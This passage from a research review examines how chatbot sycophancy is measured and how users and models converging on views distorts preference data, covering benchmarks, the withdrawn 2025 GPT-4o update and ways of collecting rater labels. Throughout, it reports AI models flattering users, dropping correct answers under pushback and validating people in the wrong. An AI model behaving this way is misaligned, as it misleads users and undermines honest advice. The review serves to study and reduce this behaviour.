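- They asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, with and without a remark such as "I really like" it or "I wrote" it, and checked whether the remark made the feedback more positive.
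- They asked a factual question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- They asked a question and mentioned a wrong answer that the user thought might be right.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet, using only poems that the assistant could attribute correctly.

All five assistants were sycophantic in some of these ways. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions where it received a scripted challenge. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they were unsure.

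A chatbot is sometimes right to give way to a user, because the user may be correct. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, therefore separates two kinds of change in a chatbot's answer under pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that *regressive* sycophancy is a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and *progressive* sycophancy is the reverse.

Newer tests also use longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 390 conversations that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some support. Of the sycophantic failures it identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven became colder toward users.

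Other tests cover flattery about a user's life and choices, where there may be no correct answer. The ELEPHANT benchmark uses advice requests, along with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. It measures whether the model validates the user, avoids direct disagreement and accepts the user's framing. It also describes the same dispute from each side and checks whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong.

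In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran several of these tests on GPT-5.4 mini with four sets of instructions. One told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one said nothing on the subject, and the other two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

| Result | Accuracy first | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
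| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Sides with both people in a dispute | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gives more positive feedback if the user likes the work | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Answers correctly after repeated pushback | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

On general knowledge questions without any pressure, the model scored 53 to 54% under all four sets of instructions, so the drop to 9% came from how it responded to the user. On the feedback test, however, the model was slightly more biased with no instructions than with instructions to be sycophantic. A single sycophancy score would hide such differences.

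### Tests on real conversations

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in what people wrote to chatbots and which replies they preferred. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

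*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred slightly more validating replies on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

Convergence can affect this kind of analysis because the users are real people, whose views can change as they chat. The raters for HH-RLHF chatted with a model before choosing between its replies. Suppose a rater picks up a view from the model's second answer, repeats it in their next message and prefers the reply that agrees with it. The analysis would record a preference for replies that match the user's beliefs, even though the belief came from the model. Sharma and colleagues' features described how the replies related to the user's beliefs but didn't capture where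 those beliefs came from.

But convergence can't explain all of the preference for sycophantic replies. In another experiment by the same team, crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. These workers had not written the question or talked with the model. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness, scoring the sycophantic reply above a detailed correction 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

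### Who changed their mind?

Suppose 100 users initially disagree with a chatbot about a question, and the chatbot is right. During the conversation, 30 users adopt the chatbot's view. The other 70 keep disagreeing, and the chatbot gives in to 20 of them. The remaining 50 conversations end in disagreement.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | (30 + 20) / 100 = 50% | How often does an initial disagreement end in agreement? |
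| Yielding among persistent users | 20 / 70 ≈ 29% | How often does the model give in to someone who keeps disagreeing? |
| Yielding among all users | 20 / 100 = 20% | How often does an initial disagreement end with the model giving in? |

Most final agreement came from users who accepted a correct answer, so it doesn't measure sycophancy. The 29% figure measures how the model responds when users keep disagreeing, which is closest to what a scripted test measures. The 20% figure is more useful for estimating how many people leave with a false belief that the model endorsed.

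The three figures can also move in different directions. Suppose a new version of the model is more persuasive, so 50 users adopt its view instead of 30, but it still yields to 29% of those who persist, or about 14 people. Final agreement rises from 50% to 64%, while yielding among all users falls from 20% to 14%. A developer could conclude from the first change that the model had become more sycophantic, or from the second that it had become less so, even though it yields to persistent users at the same rate as before.

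Even the 29% is an imperfect measure, because the 70 users who persisted are not a random sample. They may have been more confident or better at arguing than the 30 who came to agree with the model. If those 30 had persisted too, the model might have yielded to none or all of them, so its rate across all 100 users could have been anywhere from 20% to 50%.

A researcher needs to record both sides' positions at the start and end of a conversation to calculate any of these figures except final agreement. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) does this for conversations between two language models with assigned personas. It records each change of opinion by either side, including when both change on the same turn. In conversations with people, the researcher would have to ask users for their opinions, since a user who stops arguing may only be tired of the subject.

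### When the user stops disagreeing

Convergence can also hide sycophancy. A test can detect it only if the user expresses a view that the model might wrongly endorse, and a user who has adopted the model's framing may no longer do so.

In the train strike example, a user might at first think that the drivers deserve more pay. After several answers about disruption to services, they ask only when the trains will run again, which gives the model no opinion about pay to agree or disagree with. A researcher who samples this part of the conversation will find no sycophancy, even if the model would have praised any view the user expressed.

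In the worked example, this error is smaller than the overcount. The 30 users who came to agree with the model added 30 cases to final agreement. Their change of mind also hid about nine cases of yielding, assuming the model would have yielded to them at the same rate as to the others if they had persisted. The two errors would be equal only if the model always yielded.

A framing that the user picked up from the model can also produce a false positive. ELEPHANT counts a reply as sycophantic if it accepts the user's framing without question. This makes sense for a single message, where the framing must have come from the user. In a long conversation, the same rule could count a model as sycophantic for accepting the phrase "disruption to services" from a user who had learned it from the model. The model's error would then be repeating its own framing, which needs a different fix.

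These problems are likely to be worst in long conversations. Long conversations give models more chances to be sycophantic, as the results from *FIGS* suggest, and give users more time to change their minds.

### What scripts leave out

A scripted user avoids these distortions because the script is fixed. Every model gets the same challenge, "Are you sure?", whatever it has said. Since the script can't shift toward the model's position, any shift toward agreement must come from the model.

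Scripted replies make a test less realistic, because real users give new reasons, misunderstand answers, change the subject and sometimes concede a point. A scripted reply can also fit poorly with what the model has just written. A model that keeps its answer after "I don't think that's right" might still change it after a moving personal story. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises most research on sycophancy for treating it as a fixed property of an answer rather than as a process between a person and a model.

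A common compromise is to have a second language model play the user. It can respond to what the tested model writes, but it can also be persuaded. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, the personas disagreed at the start of 42 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and dataset, and most conversations ended in agreement. With Gemma, however, 60.9% of the initial disagreements lasted to the end. A sycophancy score from such a test would depend partly on which model played the user.

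Simulated users don't change their minds as people do, either. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave eight models real arguments and compared the models' judgements with people's about whether to change their view. The models agreed with people only slightly. Some models were too resistant and others too receptive.

Kirk and colleagues found similar limits when they repeated their PRISM-X experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the four tested models in roughly the right order. But it predicted individual choices much less well than people's own choices predicted each other, and its conversations differed from the real ones in their topics and in how they developed over several turns. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but not for estimating how often real users give in.

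### Words and opinions

Transcripts suggest that chatbots adopt their users' words more than users adopt theirs, as Blevins and others found, though the length of the chatbots' replies exaggerates the difference. A researcher who attributed all shared wording to chatbots mirroring users would therefore be wrong about some of it, but attributing it all to users adopting the chatbot's words would be a bigger mistake.

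Because chatbots mirror users so readily, a user who replaces "strike" with "industrial action" probably removes a case in which the model would have copied "strike". This makes the hidden error closer in size to the overcount, though still smaller. Both errors should be modest as long as users adopt relatively few words.

Opinions could follow a different pattern from word choice. A model can reuse the word "strike" while arguing against the strikers, and in the experiments with writing assistants, people's attitudes could shift even when they accepted none of the suggested words. Whether the user or the model moves further may also depend on how firmly the user holds the opinion and how the developer has instructed the model.

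In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions of both the person and the chatbot in the same conversations. Americans debated GPT-4o on questions such as whether high schools should require community service. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue against whatever view the participant held. Each debate lasted at least ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after, and the researchers had GPT-4o rate its own position at the end, based on the conversation.

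Among the 84 people who used a standard chatbot, the average gap between person and model fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points on a five-point scale. In 69 of these conversations, the person and the model moved closer without swapping positions. The model moved further in 44 of them, the person moved further in 22, and they moved equally in three. A researcher who counted all 69 as cases of the model yielding to the person would be wrong about a substantial minority.

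The conversations probably changed people's minds less than the 22 cases suggest. Participants' ratings moved by 0.87 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Ratings in a control group, who read an opposing statement instead of debating, moved by 0.75 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments may have persuaded some people in both groups, and others may just have answered a little differently the second time.

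So GPT-4o shifted more than the participants on opinions too, at least in these debates. The participants started far from the model's position, and people with such clear views are hard to persuade. The model was also arguing for an assigned position, which it may abandon more easily than a factual claim. Users without a firm opinion could shift much more, and they would express less of an opinion for the model to shift toward.

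When a participant told a personal story, GPT-4o changed its stance in the next reply 40% of the time. Emotional appeals succeeded about as often, and logical arguments did no better, at 41%. A script that only repeats "Are you sure?" can't measure the effect of any of these.

### Can users tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

Asking users does not solve the problem, because their ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to how sycophantic it is, even if they know whether they changed their minds.

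*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the actions of half of them as reasonable and justified, and to treat the same kind of behaviour from the other half as unreasonable and unjustified.

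People who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as about 9% better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In the other two experiments, people read advice about an imaginary conflict. Telling them whether the advice came from a person or an AI did not significantly change how much it swayed them.

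In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version of the chatbot they had used. Believing the chatbot was objective also made its flattery more effective.

Sycophancy and convergence occurred together in these conversations. The chatbot took the user's side, and the user then adopted its judgement that they had behaved well. Because the user rated the chatbot after adopting its judgement, the rating isn't an independent check on that judgement.

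The comparison is limited because neither version of the chatbot was impartial. People may have disliked the critical one because it was unfair to them. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a design that could help separate these effects. It compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user.

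Naveed and Fain tested a critical chatbot instructed to remain respectful. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. On a five-point scale, people rated the critical version, which put accuracy first, an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They were also least satisfied with the critical version.

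People rated the other three versions similarly, even though the share of answers still correct after repeated pushback ranged from 9% to 60%. A developer relying on satisfaction ratings would have missed that difference. However, people had not seen the models fail those factual tests, and they may have objected to the accurate version's tone rather than to its disagreement.

People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. But people became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% for the model without special instructions. People may give lower ratings to an assistant that makes them reconsider.

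People can miss sycophancy even when they have also used a less sycophantic chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a much less sycophantic one, and most could not tell the difference. One participant who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Jiang's participants noticed GPT-4o moving toward them but underestimated how far it had moved.

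Other evidence is more encouraging. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly about behaviours such as uncritical agreement rated the chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others (d = 2.32). *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who checked for sycophancy themselves. Some asked again while pretending to be a different person, and others compared the answer with another chatbot's or with a book.

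These results can be reconciled, because people seem able to recognise obvious flattery when a question draws their attention to it or when they go looking for it. A general question about quality or satisfaction doesn't prompt them to consider flattery, and a thumbs-up button is even less specific. A novice may also not know enough to recognise that an agreeable answer is wrong.

### How OpenAI's tests missed a sycophantic model

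The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 illustrates the risk of relying on such approval. Users' ratings helped train the model, and OpenAI then used similar feedback to help decide whether it was ready to release.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with some tests of behaviour. The results generally looked good, as did those of the small trial with users.

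Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and had not yet turned its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance into a release test. It weighed a few people's impressions against good scores and satisfied users, and released the model.

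Two days after the release, OpenAI recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. It then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

User feedback therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will look like an improvement in a trial that relies on their ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy helped to predict which model people preferred, which suggests the same risk. OpenAI later wrote that its user trials "didn't have the right signals" to detect the problem, and that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

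OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the problem came from user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used past conversations and fresher data. The account also doesn't provide evidence of convergence, because OpenAI did not report measuring users' opinions before and after the trial.

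## How can feedback collection detect or reduce the effect?

To find out whether raters prefer a framing because it is better or because it is familiar, a researcher has to vary what the raters read before they choose.

### An experiment to measure the effect

A researcher could randomly assign raters to talk with model A, talk with model B, or spend the same time on an unrelated task. In the train strike example, both models would give the same facts about the cancelled trains and the pay dispute, but A would present the strike mainly as a disruption and B mainly as a disagreement about pay. Everyone would then choose between the same pairs of answers without knowing where they came from. Both answers in a pair would contain the same information, but one would use A's framing and the other would use B's.

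**effect = share choosing A's framing after talking with A − share choosing it after talking with B**

If raters choose A's framing 54% of the time after talking with A and 47% after talking with B, the effect is 7 percentage points. Raters may find A's framing clearer whatever they have read, but that raises both figures and largely cancels out. The group that talked with neither model separates the two models' contributions. If this group chooses A's framing 51% of the time, talking with A raised the rate by 3 points and talking with B lowered it by 4. Better information is unlikely to explain the difference, since both models gave the same facts.

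The pairs of answers would be hard to write. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, and a researcher could do the same with framing. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not ask Prolific workers to judge vagueness, because the questions often required specialist knowledge, and raters here would have the same difficulty with technical subjects. The two answers should also be equally long, because raters tend to favour longer ones. Termignon and colleagues warn that the beginning of an answer can influence raters too much and that a slow model may seem worse. Showing both finished answers at once hides any difference in speed.

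### How many labels would it take?

With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about this many independent labels:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that choose A's framing.

| Shares choosing A's framing | Labels per group |
|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 390 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
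| 52% and 50% | 9,800 |

If each model pulls raters five points toward its own framing, the two conversation groups will differ by ten points, while each will differ from the group that had no conversation by five. Detecting the ten-point difference takes a quarter as many labels per group.

Labels from the same rater are not independent, however. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for clustered data, which here means multiplying the number of labels needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 labels per rater and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 1,560 to about 4,520, which takes 226 people. If each person worked for half an hour at £12 an hour, the rate that Kirk and colleagues paid, three such groups would cost about £4,100 in wages, which a university team could afford.

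If careless raters clicked at random for a fifth of the labels, a true share of 55% would appear as 54%, and each group would need about 2,450 independent labels instead of 1,560.

### Why check questions miss the effect

Researchers often mix questions with known answers into a labelling task to catch careless raters. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that for preference data, these questions should look like the ordinary questions and have nearly certain answers. In one version of their mathematical model, a rater either judges properly or picks at random, and the rater's answers to these questions show how often they do each. But a rater who has adopted a chatbot's framing may be working hard and still give biased labels.

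Check questions also have one clearly better answer, so exposure to a chatbot has little influence on which one raters choose. If careful raters get such a question right 97% of the time, a bias toward the wrong answer strong enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 60–40 would lower their accuracy only to 96%.

Check questions did not detect the effect in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on suggested labels. The checks were questions on which at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw a model's suggestions and those who did not, even though the suggestions greatly changed annotators' other labels.

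When two framings are equally accurate, a rater's choice between them can't be marked wrong, so the bias appears only as a difference between groups of raters. A developer could therefore mix pairs of responses that have the same content but different framings in with the ordinary pairs, and compare the choices of raters who had talked with different models.

### Asking for a judgement first

If raters record their own view before a model answers, a developer can measure how much their view changes, but this does not prevent the change. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. Their final answers depended on the AI's estimates nearly as much as on their own earlier ones. The experts became more accurate overall,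 but wrong advice led them to abandon correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%.

Researchers who study advice often calculate how far a person moves toward it:

**weight of advice = (final view − first view) / (adviser's view − first view)**

If a rater's support for the drivers falls from 70 to 61 out of 100 after a conversation in which the chatbot's answers imply a score of 40, the rater has moved 9 of the 30 points toward the chatbot's view, giving it a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that puts the average weight at about this level, although 0.5 is generally reasonable for well-intentioned advice that is independent of the person's own view. A shift toward the chatbot is therefore not a mistake in itself, but a chatbot that mirrors its users does not give independent advice.

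Asking raters for a first view takes extra time and may create an opinion they did not have, so the form should allow "no opinion". The developer should hide the rater's first view from the model, which might otherwise agree with it. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

When a model suggests labels, researchers can hide them until the annotator has made a first judgement. Duolingo researchers did this in *WhoSaidIt* to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements between annotator and model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The researchers did not compare this protocol with showing the model's labels from the start, so the results don't show how much bias it prevented. The model could also have influenced the labels in other ways, because the researchers had used it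 to help refine the labelling rules and to choose which examples to relabel.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea in a controlled experiment, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's conclusions from the start, and others saw them only after recording their own. Those who judged first agreed with the tool less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its conclusions. They took no longer, but they found the tool less useful. Because the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, agreeing with it less also meant rejecting some correct advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research.

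Conversations have no exact equivalent of this protocol, because a rater can't judge the fifth reply before reading the first four. A developer could collect more labels on first replies, but would then learn less about how the model behaves in long conversations.

### Fresh raters

A developer could instead ask people who were not in a conversation to judge the chatbot's answers. These raters would have less exposure to the chatbot's words and views than the user, though still some.

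Outsiders' judgements of a conversation can differ a good deal from the user's. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers talked with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 about a personal experience or a factual topic, then rated the conversation. Three outsiders rated 96 of the 314 conversations. The correlation between how much users liked a conversation and how much outsiders liked it was 0.14 for personal experiences and 0.35 for factual topics. The outsiders also disagreed with one another, which would lower these figures even if everyone were judging by the same standard.

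Outsiders can also mistake convergence for a natural match. In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally, while the system used words such as "Ah" and "huh". The user later wrote "Oh I don't know", apparently adapting to the system. Outsiders rated the similarity of the two styles 4.33 out of 5 on average, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders may have focused on the later resemblance, while the user may have noticed having to adjust.

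A single outside judgement is also unreliable. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single rating's reliability was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. By the same formula, reaching 0.75, which they call good, would take about 7 raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Fresh raters could therefore cost several times as much per conversation.

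### What fresh raters would miss

The main objection to fresh raters is that they may not know what made an answer useful. A programmer who has spent an hour on a bug knows that a certain fix has already failed twice, but an outsider skimming the transcript might choose the answer that suggests it again. Even experts can't easily tell from a transcript how the user experienced the conversation. In *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts rated 155 transcripts of coaching conversations on the same questions as the users, and their agreement with the users was only low to moderate.

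Removing all of a conversation's influence would also remove what people learned from it, such as the difference between a heart attack and a cardiac arrest. This objection is strongest when users want help with their own code, plans or problems, because their choices depend on facts that other people lack. It is weaker for contested political questions, where much of what the user knows may come from arguments the chatbot selected.

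A compromise would be to give fresh raters a short summary of the user's goal, what the user has tried and any facts the user has learned, without the model's phrasing. Whoever writes the summary might introduce their own framing. If the raters chose as the user did, the user's choice probably depended on useful context. If they did not, the reason could be contamination or a personal taste that the summary did not convey.

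### Waiting before the choice

A developer could keep the original raters but ask them to choose later, when the model's words are less fresh in their minds. This should reduce priming, but it would not reverse a change of opinion. Raters might also forget why an answer was useful, and some would not come back. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between their two sessions to keep them separate, but did not test whether that was long enough.

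The randomised experiment could test a delay by having half of each group choose immediately and the other half the next day. Showing that the effect had disappeared overnight would take about four times as many labels as detecting the effect itself.

### Changing the answers that raters compare

Comparing answers from different models can reduce the bias towards one of them if the developer also balances the conversations, so that half the raters talk with each model and the opposite biases roughly cancel out. If raters have talked with only one of the models, the comparison can make the bias larger. The side-by-side answers on compar:IA come close to this balance, but Termignon and colleagues note that longer, more confident or more conversational answers, or ones with more emojis, may still win for reasons unrelated to the information they contain. Balancing also doesn't remove a framing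 that both models share. It requires access to another model, and some of the labels would apply to text that the developer's own model would not have written.

Rewording both answers in neutral vocabulary would make their words equally familiar to raters, so exposure to a chatbot could no longer lead raters to favour one answer for its wording. But there may be no neutral vocabulary, as with "fetus" and "unborn child", and replacing a technical term can make an answer less precise. A framing also depends on which facts an answer mentions, so changing the words may leave it in place. If a language model does the rewording, it may add terms it tends to use. Labels on reworded answers would also contain no information about which wording people prefer, so the reward model would have to learn that from other data. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that rewriting answers to change one feature at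 a time is practical, but they did this to test reward models for biases, not to remove a chatbot's framing.

### Separating exposure from quality

A reward model could include exposure as a separate term. In the earlier formula, r stood for an answer's quality, s for how far it uses the familiar framing, and L for the strength of the pull. Adding e, which is 1 for a rater who has talked with the model and 0 for one who has not, gives:

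**(r₁ − r₂) + L × e × (s₁ − s₂)**

Suppose unexposed raters choose framing A over framing B 55% of the time, and exposed raters do so 65% of the time. The quality gap is ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, and L, the effect of exposure, is ln(0.65/0.35) − 0.20 ≈ 0.42. The developer would use both numbers to explain the labels but reward the policy only for the 0.20.

This works only if exposure varies. It is better to assign exposure at random, because people who choose to talk with a model for longer may already like it more. The developer also has to know which framing to look for. L includes anything useful that raters learned from the conversation, so leaving L out could discard good judgement along with contamination.

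Two studies have used a separate term in this way, though neither tested one for exposure. Kirk and colleagues included a term for answer length when they estimated what people liked about the models. Müller and colleagues added a term for how strict each rater was. A simpler calculation had put the reliability of the ratings at zero for 17 of their 18 questions, but with the new term they found that raters partly agreed about which conversations were better.

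### An audit for raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related problem. They suspect that raters who work under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If so, models trained on these raters' labels should offer such support more often, especially to users in distress.

The audit would give models 200 prompts, with 50 each on traumatic experiences, loneliness, neutral requests and ambiguous safety cases. Software would then measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests a next step. For a pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose three versions of Tülu 3 8B from successive stages of its training.

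Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results from this pilot, and they acknowledge that even a successful one would show only that the measurements work, not that stressed raters had caused the differences between models. So far, the framework consists of a mathematical argument, five predictions and a plan. Testing the prediction that raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing content would require records that only companies hold.

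Some of their methods could still help to detect convergence, such as looking for labels that drift during a session, or that shift for many raters at once when a developer changes the model or the instructions. If raters' choices on a fixed set of equal-content pairs changed suddenly when the developer changed only the model the raters talked with, exposure would be a likely cause.

### What a dataset should record

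Outside researchers can rarely make such checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets often include times but not always rater IDs, and usually omit what raters had seen before. To let others test for convergence, a dataset should record:

- an anonymous ID for each rater, and the turn number and time of each label
- all the model text the rater had already seen, including rejected answers, with the version of the model that wrote it
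- the rater's first stance, including "no opinion", and whether the rater gave it before reading an answer
- any label that a model suggested, and when the rater saw it
- the order of the answers on the screen
- how the rater came to talk with that model, whether by random assignment or by choice

If raters favour a model more on later turns, its framing may have influenced them, or the raters who liked it may have talked for longer. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the turn number alone, but they can with random assignment. They can also use the earlier text to check whether raters favour the framing they had read, and raters' first stance to check whether they already held that view.

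These records may reveal who a person is, because they link many conversations to one ID. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues got participants' consent to link their new answers to their old ones. A developer who can't release the conversations could instead publish how often each framing appeared in what a rater had read. But other researchers could then test only for the framings the developer chose to count.
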